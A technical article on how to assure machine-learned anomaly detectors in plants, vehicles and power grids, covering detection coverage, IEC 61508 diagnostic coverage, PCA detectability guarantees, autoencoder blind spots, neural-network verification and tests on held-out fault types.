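# Assuring machine-learned anomaly detectors in industrial plants, vehicles and power systems

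## Learned monitors in industrial plants and what detection coverage means

A learned anomaly detector compares measurements from a machine or process with a model fitted to earlier measurements, and raises an alarm when the two differ by too much. Engineers attach such detectors to pumps, turbines, gearboxes, vehicles and electricity networks. All of these are cyber-physical systems, meaning physical processes that computers measure and control. A hand-written limit, such as an alarm at a bearing temperature of 90 °C, works for a fault that an engineer foresaw, but a learned detector may also catch unforeseen faults because it requires only a good enough model of normal operation.

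That ability is much harder to check than a temperature limit. What evidence shows that a learned detector will catch kinds of fault that were absent from its training and tuning data? Can anyone certify what share of such faults it will catch?

A fault here is a defect or degradation in the monitored system, such as a worn bearing, a drifting sensor or a software bug. A failure is the event in which equipment stops doing what it should. Attacks can produce similar symptoms, and *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (Abshari and Sridhar, 2025) points out that most reviews of the field concentrate on attacks. It cites the North American blackout of 2003, which began with a software bug and an operator's error, not an attack, and affected more than 50 million people.

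### From a pump to an alarm

For example, a vibration sensor on the bearing housing of a cooling-water pump in a chemical plant might take 10,000 readings a second (the numbers here are illustrative). A single reading is not very informative on its own, so software reduces each minute's 600,000 readings to a few features, such as the overall vibration level and the energy at frequencies where a damaged bearing tends to vibrate. Suppose the vibration level for one minute is 3.1 millimetres per second.

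Whether 3.1 is high depends on what the pump is doing. The model, fitted to several months of healthy running, takes the pump's speed and flow as inputs and predicts 2.0. The residual is the measurement minus the prediction, or 1.1. Residuals on healthy data had a standard deviation of 0.2, so the anomaly score is 1.1 divided by 0.2, or 5.5. This is above the plant's threshold of 4, so the monitor raises an alarm, perhaps only after three consecutive minutes above the threshold so that a passing forklift does not trigger it. A control-room operator then responds by looking at the trend, starting the standby pump and sending a technician to the bearing.

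A fault can be missed at any point in this chain. The sensor may be on the wrong bearing, averaging over a minute may hide a knock that lasts a tenth of a second, or the operator may have stopped looking.

Real detectors differ widely in their models and in how their thresholds are set. *AI-based Anomaly Detection for Technical Systems* (Morozov and Ding, 2022) describes a detector that uses a neural network for sequences to predict a signal's next value from the last 50. Its threshold can be based on a normal distribution or move with the data. The paper also distinguishes three forms of anomaly. A point anomaly is a lone spike. A contextual anomaly is a value that is abnormal only in certain conditions, such as a vibration level that is normal at full speed but abnormal at half speed. In a collective anomaly, each value looks normal but the sequence is wrong, as when a frozen sensor repeats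 one plausible number for an hour. The pump monitor above scores each minute separately, so it could miss a frozen sensor.

### Normal data and labelled faults

The pump's model was trained on healthy data alone. Engineers can instead collect examples of each fault, label them (bearing wear, seal leak, misalignment) and train a classifier to tell them apart. Morozov and Ding say classifiers perform well if there are enough labelled faults. A classifier also identifies the type of fault, which helps the technician. But it can assign only the labels it was trained on, so it will give a new kind of fault one of those labels, quite possibly "normal".

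Detectors trained on normal data need no fault labels. Some predict the next value, as in the example above. Others, called autoencoders, compress the data and then reconstruct them, and are expected to reconstruct unfamiliar data badly. PETRAS's *Machine Learning-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, a guideline for industry from a British research centre, recommends detectors that need few or no labels as the first choice against new kinds of attack, and the same reasoning applies to unseen faults. But a detector that learns only normal behaviour needs training data free of anomalies, and plants will often struggle to be sure of that. If the pump's bearing was already worn during the months of recording, the model treats wear as normal.

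Such a detector also responds to unfamiliar data whatever the cause. Abshari and Sridhar give the example that a temperature spike might come from an attack meant to damage equipment or from ordinary variation at peak demand. A fault that doesn't change the measured features produces no alarm, however good the model is.

Plants have few fault records, partly because they buy reliable equipment and replace parts before they break. If a device has one dangerous failure per million hours, it fails about once in 114 years, and a site with 50 such devices would wait more than two years, on average, for each failure. The records are also imperfect. Lundteigen (2026), in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, a Norwegian university course text, notes that limited time and resources can prevent staff from identifying the underlying cause of a failure. Morozov and Ding propose adding samples from a database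 of faults to recorded normal data, but this helps only with faults included in the database.

A fault type is unseen only if it was used neither to train the detector nor to tune it. If engineers choose the threshold using past seal leaks, seal leaks are no longer unseen faults for that detector, even if the model never trained on one.

### Counting the errors

A missed detection is a fault without an alarm, and a false alarm is an alarm when nothing is wrong. Lowering the alarm threshold generally reduces missed detections but increases false alarms. Detection delay is the time from the start of a fault to the alarm. An alarm that comes after a bearing has seized, for example, is too late to prevent the damage. Recall is the share of faulty cases that the detector flags, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct.

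Suppose the pump monitor scores 10,000 minutes, about a week, of which 20 are faulty. It flags 18 of the 20, a recall of 90%. It also flags 1% of the 9,980 healthy minutes, roughly 100. Of the roughly 118 flagged minutes, 18 are faulty, a precision of about 15%. Even a 1% false alarm rate means about 14 false alarms a day. PETRAS advises operators to take false alarms into account because they distract staff.

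Researchers often combine precision and recall into one number, the F-score. F1 weights them equally, while F2 treats recall as twice as important. For this monitor, F1 is 0.26 and F2 is 0.45. A published F-score therefore means little unless the reader knows its weighting and how rare faults were in the test data. It also doesn't measure detection delay.

Measuring recall by the minute can hide missed faults. If one fault lasts 1,000 minutes and nine others last ten minutes each, a detector that catches only the long one has a recall of 92% by the minute but 10% by the fault. Detection coverage is measured by the fault, as the share of a stated set of faults that the detector flags in time for a response.

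### Diagnostic coverage in IEC 61508

Safety engineers already had a measure with a similar name. It belongs to IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for functional safety, which deals with electrical and electronic systems that keep a process safe, such as a circuit that shuts a pump down when pressure climbs too high. A dangerous failure is, roughly, one that stops such a system from acting when someone needs it. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023) repeats the standard's definition of diagnostic coverage (DC) as the fraction of dangerous failures that automatic on-line tests detect:

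DC = (rate of detected dangerous failures) / (rate of all dangerous failures)

Schneider Electric's *diagnostic coverage* entry gives the rate of undetected dangerous failures as the dangerous failure rate multiplied by (1 − DC). With a dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour and 90% coverage, the undetected rate is 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ per hour. Across 1,000 such devices running all year, there would be about nine dangerous failures, of which roughly one would stay hidden until a periodic test or until someone needs the device.

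The final draft of the standard's hardware part (IEC, 1999) set low, medium and high coverage at 60%, 90% and 99%, and listed the faults that tests must detect to reach each level. According to IFA (2017), the research institute of the German accident insurers, the machinery standard ISO 13849-1 uses the same figures as the lower limits of its bands and counts coverage below 60% as none.

| Band | Coverage | Undetected, from 10⁻⁶ per hour | Sensor faults that tests must detect |
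|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% to under 90% | at most 4 × 10⁻⁷ | Stuck signal |
| Medium | 90% to under 99% | at most 10⁻⁷ | Stuck, open or short-circuited signal; drift; oscillation |
| High | 99% and above | at most 10⁻⁸ | Stuck, open or short-circuited signal; drift; oscillation |

To estimate coverage, an engineer lists the ways each component of the device can fail (its failure modes), decides which are dangerous and assigns a rate to each. The engineer then estimates what fraction of these failures the tests would detect and adds up the rates. Lundteigen works through a small network circuit with fictitious rates. A voltage limiter that fails open, for instance, contributes 0.5 dangerous failures per billion hours, of which 0.4 count as detected. For the whole circuit, the detected rate is 7.44 per billion hours and the undetected rate is 0.16, so coverage is 7.44 / 7.60, or 97.9%.

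Suppose the engineer had overlooked one dangerous failure mode that no test detects, with a rate of 1 per billion hours. True coverage would be 7.44 / 8.60, or 86.5%, and the circuit would fall from the medium band to the low one, but the engineer could not find the omission by checking the arithmetic.

### Why a monitor for unlisted faults fits the definition badly

The main reason to buy a learned detector is to catch faults that the analyst did not list, but these faults have no row in that table and no rate, so they count in neither the numerator nor the denominator of the fraction. IFA describes the denominator as "all conceivable dangerous failures", which in practice means the failures the analyst thought of.

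The formula also assumes constant failure rates, as IEC notes, but bearings become more likely to fail as they wear out. The diagnostic tests check for faults in the safety system itself, in its sensors and relays, whereas the pump monitor checks for faults in the pump. A learned monitor that checks a safety sensor for drift comes much closer to the definition. Finally, the calculation assumes that the system stays safe once a test has found the fault. Detection is "only the beginning", in IFA's words, because something still has to bring the machine to a safe state in time.

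IEC takes account of failures nobody can describe. For the part of a processor that executes instructions, the entry at the 99% level is "No definite failure assumption", and IEC accepts that comparing the outputs of processing units can reach that level if the comparison is good enough. A comparison can expose a wrong answer whatever caused it. One might argue that a learned model is a second channel of the same sort, with its prediction in place of the other processor's output.

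The analogy holds only in part. Two processors doing the same calculation should agree exactly, so a wrong result in one shows up as a difference. A pump and its model agree only roughly, and a fault shows up only if it pushes the features past the threshold. How often that happens differs from fault to fault, and no one can determine it from the design. Similarly, IFA notes that conventional tests that rely on the process itself to reveal a fault can be anywhere from 0 to 99% effective, depending on the application.

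### Fault populations

A coverage figure therefore needs a fault population, meaning a set of faults and their relative frequencies. Suppose the pump monitor catches 95% of bearing faults and 40% of seal leaks. At a plant where four in five faults are bearing faults and the rest are seal leaks, its coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 40% = 84%. At a plant with gritty water, where those proportions are reversed, the same monitor with the same settings covers 51%. Both figures are correct, but a buyer who relied on the 84% figure at the second plant would greatly overestimate the monitor's coverage there.

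Unseen faults make this worse, because nobody knows how often they occur or how likely the monitor is to detect them. Suppose one fault in ten at the first plant is of a kind nobody has listed. The 84% then applies only to the other nine-tenths, and overall coverage is between 76%, if the monitor misses every unlisted fault, and 86%, if it catches them all. The one-in-ten figure is a guess, and a larger share of unlisted faults would widen the range.

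"Coverage" also has an unrelated meaning in conformal prediction, a statistical method for attaching error guarantees to a model's output. There it means the share of cases in which the predicted range contains the true value, so 99% coverage does not mean that a detector catches 99% of faults.

### Advisory monitors and monitors that safety depends on

How much evidence a plant needs depends on what happens when the monitor misses a fault. The pump monitor is advisory if maintenance staff use it to plan their work and the inspections, automatic shutdown and relief valve stay as they were. A miss then costs money but does not make the plant less safe than before. Safety depends on the monitor if it triggers the shutdown or if the plant has given up an inspection because of it. Credit is a regulator's permission to rely on a monitor to replace or reduce another safety measure.

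Lundteigen's *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* illustrates what reliance involves with a valve that closes unexpectedly about once a year, causing pressure to build up in a tank. The plant can tolerate overpressure only once in 1,000 years. An automatic shutdown that fails on one demand in 100 and a relief valve that fails on one in ten together provide the required reduction by a factor of 1,000. In this kind of analysis, the ordinary control system can count for a factor of ten at most, and it counts for nothing if the trouble started there.

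Adding an advisory monitor to the tank changes none of these numbers. Anyone replacing the automatic shutdown with a learned monitor would have to show that the monitor and everything that acts on its alarm together fail on no more than one demand in 100. Those demands would include every fault that can overpressure the tank, listed or not.

Which kind of monitor a plant has depends on how the plant uses it, not on the product label. A crew that extends its inspection interval from one month to three because the monitor has raised no alarms has begun to rely on it. IFA accepts reliance on manual intervention only in exceptional cases, because experience shows that people often fail to take the necessary measures through idleness, pressure of work or poor information. By that standard, it would be hard to credit the response in the pump example, where an operator looks at a trend and starts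 a standby pump.

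## Working out which faults a detector must catch

Once engineers have fitted a detector, they can calculate from its formulas which changes in the readings would push the anomaly score over the threshold, including changes that have never occurred in the plant. For simple detectors, this calculation can guarantee that a certain kind of fault will raise an alarm if it exceeds a certain size. The guarantees for neural networks are much weaker.

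### Principal component analysis

Engineers still use principal component analysis (PCA), an old method. *OperAItor* (2026), a system of AI agents for running chemical processes, uses it to monitor 42 features, 34 of them process measurements. Its PCA model is based on about 25 hours of simulated normal operation, and the system confirms a fault after three consecutive samples exceed a threshold.

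Each sample has 42 features, so it is a point in 42-dimensional space. Samples from a healthy plant fill only a small part of that space because the features are physically related. When a pump speeds up, for example, its flow, outlet pressure and power all rise. The points therefore lie close to a flat sheet with far fewer dimensions, which PCA finds by computing the directions in which normal data vary most. It then splits each new sample into the nearest point on the sheet and a residual at right angles to the sheet. The detector raises an alarm when the residual's length exceeds a threshold d.

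### The size at which an alarm is certain

If a fault adds a fixed amount to the readings, the faulty readings are x = h + f·v, where h is what the sensors would have read without the fault and f is the size of the fault. The direction v is a unit vector that gives each sensor's share of the change.

Taking the residual is a linear operation, so the residual of x is the residual of h plus f times the residual of v. When two arrows lie end to end, the distance from start to finish is at least the difference between their lengths. Writing |r(x)| for the length of the residual of x, this gives

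|r(x)| ≥ f·|r(v)| − |r(h)|

If the healthy part of the reading would not have raised an alarm by itself, |r(h)| is at most d. The faulty reading's residual is then at least f·|r(v)| − d, which is above d whenever

f·|r(v)| > 2d

One d is the threshold, and the other allows for the worst case, in which ordinary noise points in exactly the opposite direction to the fault. Smaller faults may or may not raise an alarm.

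Dunia and Qin gave the condition in 1998, in *A unified geometric approach to process and sensor fault identification and reconstruction*, for faults along a single direction, which can represent a broken sensor or a problem in the process itself. They derived it more rigorously in *Joint diagnosis of process and sensor faults using principal component analysis*. Later that year, *Subspace Approach to Multidimensional Fault Identification and Reconstruction* (Dunia and Qin, 1998) extended the analysis to faults that can move the readings in several directions at once, with conditions that are necessary as well as sufficient.

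### Three redundant sensors

Suppose three sensors measure the same temperature, and their normal readings agree apart from a little noise. The sheet is then the line along which all three readings are equal. At the nearest point on this line, each reading equals the average of the three, so the residual is how far each sensor departs from that average. Here d = 1.

A bias in the first sensor has the direction v = (1, 0, 0). Subtracting the average of these numbers, 1/3, gives the residual (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), whose length is √(4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9) = 0.816. An alarm is certain when f × 0.816 > 2, so any bias above 2.45 will trigger one. By symmetry, the same figure holds for the other two sensors, and the calculation requires no examples of a biased sensor.

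Suppose the sensors read 10.1, 9.9 and 10.0, and the first then develops a bias of 3. The readings become 13.1, 9.9 and 10.0, which average 11.0. The residual is (2.1, −1.1, −1.0), with a length of 2.57, and the detector raises an alarm.

Now suppose all three sensors drift upwards by 3. The readings are 13.1, 12.9 and 13.0, their average is 13.0, and the residual length is 0.14, the same as before the drift. An equal drift in all three sensors adds nothing to the residual, so this detector never catches it, however large it becomes. Such a drift lies in a blind direction of the detector. This matters in practice because identical sensors may age in the same way, and an attacker who knows the model can choose a blind direction.

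The same arithmetic applies to two sensors that drift together. If the first two both read high by b, the residual is (b/3, b/3, −2b/3), and an alarm is again certain once b exceeds 2.45. The third sensor would produce the same residual if it alone read low by b, so although the detector catches the fault, the technician may well go to the one healthy sensor.

A second test can partly cover the blind direction. PCA monitors often include a statistic called T², which measures how far a sample has moved along the sheet compared with normal variation. Suppose the average of the three sensors normally varies with a standard deviation of 5, and the T² alarm sounds when that average is more than 10 (two standard deviations) from its usual centre. If the true temperature is 10 below the centre, a common drift must exceed 20 to trigger the alarm, so the guaranteed size is 20, compared with 2.45 for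 a single sensor. T² also responds when the plant moves to a new operating point for good reasons. Yue and Qin merged the two tests into one score and derived detectability conditions for it in *Reconstruction-based fault identification using a combined index*.

Adding a different kind of sensor works better. With a fourth sensor that doesn't share the drift, and with d still 1, an equal drift of b in the other three produces a residual of length 0.866·b, so an alarm is certain when b exceeds 2.31. The most practical use of the analysis is probably to show engineers, before they install a monitor, which faults it can't detect and which extra measurement would help.

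### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee does not limit how long a growing fault can go undetected. If a sensor drifts by 0.1 a month, its bias takes just over two years to reach 2.45, and whether that counts towards detection coverage depends on how much bias the plant can tolerate in the meantime. Averaging 25 independent readings cuts the noise to a fifth, so d could fall to 0.2 and the guaranteed bias to 0.49. But a fault that lasts for one reading would shrink 25-fold in the average. Raising the threshold to avoid false alarms increases the guaranteed bias, which is 3.67 with d = 1.5.

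The derivation also assumes that the healthy part of the reading stays under the threshold. This is only mostly true, because engineers usually set the threshold from a sample of normal data, and some healthy readings will exceed any limit set that way. For instance, Steude, Diedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Diagnosis for Large Cyber-Physical-Systems with Minimal Prior Information*, suggest flagging a subsystem when its residual is two standard deviations above the mean on normal data kept out of training.

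Sun and Qin (2018), in *Maximizing Fault Detectability with Closed-Loop Control*, simulated a process with one measured output and one controller. They set the threshold at 2.56 so that 95% of healthy readings fell inside it, which made 5.12 the smallest shift guaranteed to be detected. When they shifted the output by 4.56, the monitor flagged 94.3% of 300 faulty samples. After they retuned the controller to reduce the output's normal variation, the same shift met their version of the condition for guaranteed detection, and the monitor flagged 97.7%. The guarantee therefore covers only about 98% of samples, because healthy variation sometimes exceeds its limit. If a fault persists, the monitor will usually catch it within the next few readings.

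The same work shows that a controller can change what a monitor detects. In a second test the fault was in the controller's output, and the monitor missed nearly half the faulty samples under the original controller but none when the controller was switched off. Feedback can also keep a fault from showing in some sensor readings. If a heat exchanger fouls, the controller keeps the temperature normal by opening the steam valve further, so only the valve position reveals the fault. *OperAItor* therefore includes controller outputs among its features.

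The model is linear, but many relations in a plant are curved. Fitting a linear model to a curved relation leaves residuals even in healthy data, so the engineer has to choose a larger d, which increases every guaranteed size.

The most important assumption for unseen faults is that someone can write down v, the fault's direction. This is easy for sensor biases, because there is one direction per sensor and an engineer can go through them all in a few minutes. A fault in the process affects many sensors at once, and finding its direction requires a simulation or a record of the fault. For a fault that nobody has thought of, the analysis shows only that the monitor will catch it if it is large enough and does not lie along the sheet. A leak upsets the balance between flow in and flow out, so it should leave a residual. But a fault that preserves the usual physical relations, such as cooling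 water that arrives too warm, can move the readings along the sheet as a warm day would, and the monitor may miss it.

### Networks that reconstruct faulty readings

An autoencoder is a nonlinear version of the same idea. Its anomaly score is again the length of a residual, so it detects a fault only if the network reconstructs the faulty data badly.

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that autoencoders can fail to detect anomalies. A linear autoencoder trained to the optimum learns the same subspace as PCA, so it misses deviations in the same directions as PCA does. Any point in that subspace has zero reconstruction error, however far it is from the normal data.

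Most modern networks use units called ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Within the normal data, different units switch on and off, which makes the network nonlinear. Far outside the data, no more units switch, so the network is effectively linear and can have blind directions there too. Bouman and Heskes trained small networks on two-dimensional data and found areas of near-perfect reconstruction well outside the training points, and in one case between two clusters. Networks with sigmoid units, which level off for large inputs, mostly avoided the problem outside the data but still had it between clusters.

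Bouman and Heskes found the same failure in a network trained on images of the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7. They searched for an image that resembled none of these digits but that the network could reconstruct, and found one with an error of 0.014. The lowest error on any normal image was 8.47, so the detector would rate this odd shape as more normal than every image it had trained on. Such failures did not appear in every training run, and in some runs they vanished after one pass through the data and came back after the next. Good performance on normal data does not rule them out. They recommend that users at least search a trained network for such inputs, although a search that finds nothing does not prove there are none.

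Forecasting networks have a related weakness. Their inputs usually include the sensor's own recent values, so a fault affects the forecast as well as the measurement. For example, if a forecaster simply predicts that the next value will equal the last one, a sudden bias of 3 gives a residual of 3 once. The residual then returns to zero because the forecasts contain the bias too, and a monitor that waits for three consecutive exceedances would never raise an alarm. Real forecasters use older values too, but their forecasts can still follow a slow enough drift. The pump monitor described earlier avoids this because it predicts vibration from speed and flow, not from past vibration.

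### Reachable but improbable states

*Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) describes the problem more generally. Reconstruction error measures whether the network can reproduce a state, which the paper calls reachability. A detector needs to measure how likely that state is in normal operation.

Suppose a plant runs either at low load, with a valve 20% open and a flow of 20, or at high load, with the valve 80% open and a flow of 80. The valve then jams halfway, and the readings are 50 and 50. Both values are within their normal ranges and agree with each other, so a network that has learned to reproduce both loads will probably reproduce this state too. But the plant normally passes through this state in a few seconds, so an hour there is a clear sign of a fault.

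The LatAD detector compresses each window of readings into 10 to 16 numbers and uses a Gaussian mixture (a sum of bell-shaped clusters) to estimate how densely normal data fill each region of that smaller space. Low density gives a high anomaly score. LatAD does this for the whole plant and also for groups of closely correlated sensors, so that a disturbance in a few sensors is not masked by hundreds of healthy ones. Rare but legitimate states such as start-up also have low density, so LatAD also scores each window against its nearest cluster, regardless of how common that cluster is.

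Apartsin and Aperstein used recordings from three test plants: WADI (water distribution, 123 channels), SWaT (water treatment, 51 channels) and HAI (an industrial control rig, 59 channels). The anomalies in all three are attacks that researchers carried out, so the results are only indirect evidence about faults. Apartsin and Aperstein first removed the easy anomalies. They labelled an anomaly easy if any single sensor's average over a window was further from normal than in 99% of the normal training windows, and difficult otherwise. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous window scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

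| AUROC on difficult anomalies | WADI (19 windows) | HAI (167 windows) | SWaT (38 windows) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single-sensor deviation | 0.307 | 0.340 | 0.943 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.425 | 0.757 | 0.939 |
| USAD (paired autoencoders) | 0.305 | 0.477 | 0.867 |
| TranAD (transformer network) | 0.325 | 0.444 | 0.867 |
| LatAD | 0.796 | 0.849 | 0.969 |

USAD and TranAD scored 0.90 or more on the easy anomalies at all three plants, but did no better than guessing on the difficult ones at WADI and HAI.

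To check their explanation, Apartsin and Aperstein made 1,000 artificial states, each the average of two normal WADI windows from different operating regimes. An autoencoder reconstructed these states better than real normal data, so its reconstruction error had an AUROC of 0.08 for detecting them, while the density score had an AUROC of 0.72. This supports their explanation, but averaging also smooths the data, which makes the states easier to reconstruct, and real faults may not be as smooth.

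The evidence for LatAD is weaker than the table suggests. Its lead over the plain autoencoder on HAI is statistically significant, at 0.09 with a 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.16. On WADI, its lead over the next-best method falls just short of significance, and the difficult SWaT windows all come from a single attack. When Apartsin and Aperstein used a stricter definition of difficult, LatAD scored 0.675 on HAI, against 0.622 for a simple linear method, and slightly below an older method on WADI. Even with the best possible threshold, chosen in hindsight, its F1 on the difficult HAI windows was 0.36, compared with 0.34 for the autoencoder. Reconstruction can still be useful, since it was the strongest component of LatAD's own score on SWaT.

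A model that has to cover many kinds of normal operation tends to accept too much as normal. *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (Islam and Carden, 2026) compares one autoencoder for all product grades with separate models for each grade, using the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant. The two approaches did about equally well on the usual measures, but in stress tests that simulated attacks, the single model missed 77.8% of the scenarios and the separate models missed none. Dividing up normal operation differently can therefore greatly change what a detector catches without changing its scores on the usual measures.

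### Proofs about neural detectors

For PCA, one line of algebra covers all faults along a given direction. The closest equivalent for a neural network is formal verification, in which software computes the set of all outputs the network can produce from a given set of inputs.

For an autoencoder that monitors the three temperature sensors, an engineer could define a set of faulty readings, such as every combination with a common temperature between 5 and 15, noise of up to 0.2 per sensor, and a bias between 2.5 and 5 on the first sensor. The software calculates a lower limit for the anomaly score over the whole set. If that limit is above the threshold, the detector catches every fault in the set, including those nobody has tested. The engineer still has to describe both the fault and healthy operation. This is easy with three sensors, but with 123 channels, giving each channel its own range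 would include many combinations that never occur in the plant.

The amount of computation a proof needs limits the size of the network that can be checked. Each ReLU unit that could be on or off within the input set can double the number of cases, so 30 such units can produce a billion cases. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) describes how exact tools turn the network into a large optimisation problem with a yes-or-no variable for each unit, and cites a result that no efficient exact method is likely to exist even for networks whose weights contain random noise. The problem is harder still if the proof must allow for errors in the stored weights, such as a flipped bit in the monitor's memory.

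Faster methods calculate a set that is certain to contain all the outputs but may be too large. If the whole set clears the threshold, the proof is valid; otherwise, the answer is unknown. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that can use either kind of method. One test used a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 256 to 1,024 units and allowed errors in one layer's weights about as large as the rounding errors of 8-bit storage. The tool proved that the classification would hold for 69 of 100 images, whereas an earlier method could prove this for only 13. The tool also verified networks that estimate voltages in a 24-bus model of a power grid. Many plant monitors are no larger than these networks, so verifying one seems feasible. However, these proofs concern classifications and voltage estimates, and proving that a detector catches a class of faults would be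 new work for each detector.

Another approach is to design the network so that a proof is easy. Diop and Plantevit (2026), in *Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data*, built an autoencoder that describes each sample by how well it fits a set of learned boxes, where a box is a range for every feature. If a sample lies beyond all the boxes on every feature that the boxes restrict, its description collapses to nearly the same code whatever its values, and the network outputs nearly the same reconstruction each time. The error is then at least

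(average distance per feature from the sample to that fixed reconstruction) − (a small correction)

If the lower bound on the anomaly score is above the threshold, the detector is certain to raise an alarm. The bound held for every point that Diop and Plantevit checked on six datasets, none of which came from a plant. It requires a restricted version of the network's two-layer decoder, which lowered the mean AUROC from 0.908 to 0.851. It also gives no guarantee when only some of the features are abnormal, which they describe as the usual case. It therefore does not cover a single biased sensor, the fault that PCA handles best.

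Other certificates limit how much a detector's output can change. In *Fortifying Time Series*, Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026) add random noise to a window of readings many times and use a percentile of the resulting scores as the new score. They can then calculate, with 99.9% confidence, a distance within which no change to the window will flip the decision. The distance allows for small shifts in timing. This protects an alarm against an attacker who makes small changes to hide it.

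But the certificate also applies to healthy windows that raise no alarm, so any unseen fault that moves the readings by less than the certified distance will go undetected. To guarantee detection, engineers need a lower limit on how much a fault raises the score, and certificates of this kind provide an upper limit.

For networks too large for exact analysis, Tumlin and colleagues offer a mode that samples inputs from the set and attaches a probability to the result. The engineer then learns that the detector very probably catches a stated share of faults like those sampled, but no longer that it catches every fault in the set. That share depends on how the engineer chose to sample the faults.

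## Testing detectors on faults left out of training

Engineers can test a detector on recorded examples of a fault even when nobody can describe that fault with a formula. The results are evidence of how the detector handles unseen faults only if engineers kept that kind of fault out of both training and tuning.

The usual test of a machine-learning model uses the same types of fault it was trained on. Engineers shuffle the labelled data, train on 80% and test on the other 20%. If the cooling-water pump's records contain 50 seal leaks, about 40 go into training and about ten into the test. A good score on those ten shows only that the model recognises leaks like those it trained on.

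In a held-out fault test, the engineer takes all 50 seal leaks out of the training data, trains the model on the rest, and measures what share of the leaks it flags. The engineer then puts the leaks back and repeats the test for each of the other fault types, such as bearing wear and misalignment. A model trained on all the faults provides the baseline. If the baseline model flags 95% of leaks and the model trained without leaks flags 20%, most of the detector's ability to detect leaks came from the leak examples in its training data.

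### The gas pipeline experiment

Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022) set out this test in *A False Sense of Security?* for industrial intrusion detectors, which look for attacks on control systems. Their data came from a small gas pipeline built for security research, where a controller regulates the pressure with a pump and a valve, and a single sensor measures it. The recording has 274,628 network packets, about 22% of them from attacks. The attacks fall into 35 types in seven categories, including false pressure readings, malicious commands and scans of the network.

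The researchers tested three published classifiers: a random forest (which combines the votes of many decision trees), a support vector machine (which draws a boundary between classes) and a neural network that processes packets in sequence. They had hoped to include detectors from four other papers, but when they wrote to the teams responsible, they received only one reply, which was negative. They rebuilt the detectors themselves but could not reproduce the published results.

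For each category, they ran a five-fold cross-validation. They divided the data into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set. In each run, they also moved every packet of the omitted category from the training data to the test data. The seven categories required 35 training runs per model, and leaving out the 35 attack types one at a time required another 175.

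The results ranged from almost complete failure to no loss of detection. The random forest caught 97.8% of malicious parameter commands, such as changes to the target pressure, when it had trained on them and 2.2% when it had not. (The paper's abstract gives 3.2% as the lowest rate.) The neural network's recall on malicious commands that change the state of a device fell from 90.3% to 6.3%. But with malicious function codes left out of training, the random forest still caught 100% of them and the neural network 99.9%, though the support vector machine caught only 54.1%. Precision, the share of alarms that were correct, fell by at most 1.6 percentage points in any of these runs, so an engineer who looked only at precision would have seen little change.

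These are shares of packets, so they don't measure detection coverage. An attack that sends 100 packets might trigger an alarm even at a recall of 2.2%. But packets from the same attack tend to look alike, so a model that misses one will probably miss most of the others.

The function codes caused so little trouble because the models had already learned from network scans in the training data that unfamiliar codes mean an attack. In Modbus, the pipeline's communication protocol, each message carries a code for the operation it requests, and some of the scans also used codes that never occur in normal operation.

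Kus and colleagues checked for such overlaps by training on one category at a time. A random forest trained only on simple false pressure readings caught 55.0% of the more complex false readings. Adding five more categories, so that only the complex readings were left out of training, raised this to 55.8%. Nearly all of its success with this "unknown" category therefore came from a single similar one.

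The result of a held-out test therefore depends on how finely the tester divides the faults. Several of the 12 types of parameter command come in pairs that manipulate the same value. Leaving out one type usually did little harm because the other type in its pair remained in the training data, whereas leaving out all 12 produced the 2.2%. Similarly, leaving out cracks in a bearing's inner ring but training on cracks in the outer ring is an easier test than leaving out both.

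Attacks 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 all replace the pressure reading with random values, and the dataset's documentation does not distinguish between them. All three models still caught 1.1 and 1.3 without training on them, but their recall on 1.2 dropped sharply when it was left out of training. Kus and colleagues found from the packets that 1.1 and 1.3 send impossible values, such as 0 or 6.9 × 10³¹, whereas 1.2 mostly sends plausible ones, such as 7.52. A hand-written limit would catch the impossible values. Attack 1.2 is especially relevant to sensor faults because it more closely resembles a failing sensor whose wrong readings stay within the normal range.

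All three models were trained on labelled attacks as well as normal traffic. The experiment is strong evidence that such classifiers mostly learn the attacks in their training data, but it did not directly test detectors trained only on normal data.

In 2026, *Evaluating the capability of machine learning models to detect unknown cyberattacks* compared seven classifiers with three anomaly detectors on traffic from digital electricity substations, again leaving out one type of attack at a time. The models were nearly perfect on known attacks, but their results on omitted attacks depended heavily on the type of attack and the threshold. Moving the threshold greatly improved detection of the hardest attack, but an attack used to set the threshold no longer counts as unseen.

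### Detectors trained only on normal operation

If a detector trains only on normal data and nobody tunes its settings to suit known faults, an ordinary benchmark run is already a held-out test, because every fault in the test data is unseen.

The most prominent benchmark dataset comes from the Secure Water Treatment (SWaT) testbed, a small working treatment plant in Singapore. It contains a week of normal operation followed by four days in which researchers carried out 36 attacks on the process. One attack raised the reported level of a water tank by a millimetre every second.

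Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues, in *GeCos Replacing Experts*, compared six detectors in 2025 on SWaT and three other public datasets. All six trained on data without attacks. Their own detector, GeCo, searches for an equation that predicts each signal from a few others. For the SWaT tank it found

level now = level one step earlier + 0.192 × inflow − 0.197 × outflow + 0.009

which is close to what an engineer would write, since the level depends on how much water flows in and out. GeCo keeps a running total of its prediction errors, subtracts an allowance for normal error at each step, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. The total can therefore build up to an alarm even on a slow drift, where each error is small.

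The table gives the share of attacks that each detector caught, with the number of false alarms in brackets. BATADAL is a water distribution network with one measurement an hour.

| Detector | SWaT (36 attacks) | WADI (14) | HAI (50) | BATADAL (14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeCo (fitted equations) | 86% (4) | 79% (0) | 90% (8) | 100% (0) |
| SIMPLE (four basic checks) | 75% (18) | 64% (8) | 88% (4) | 71% (4) |
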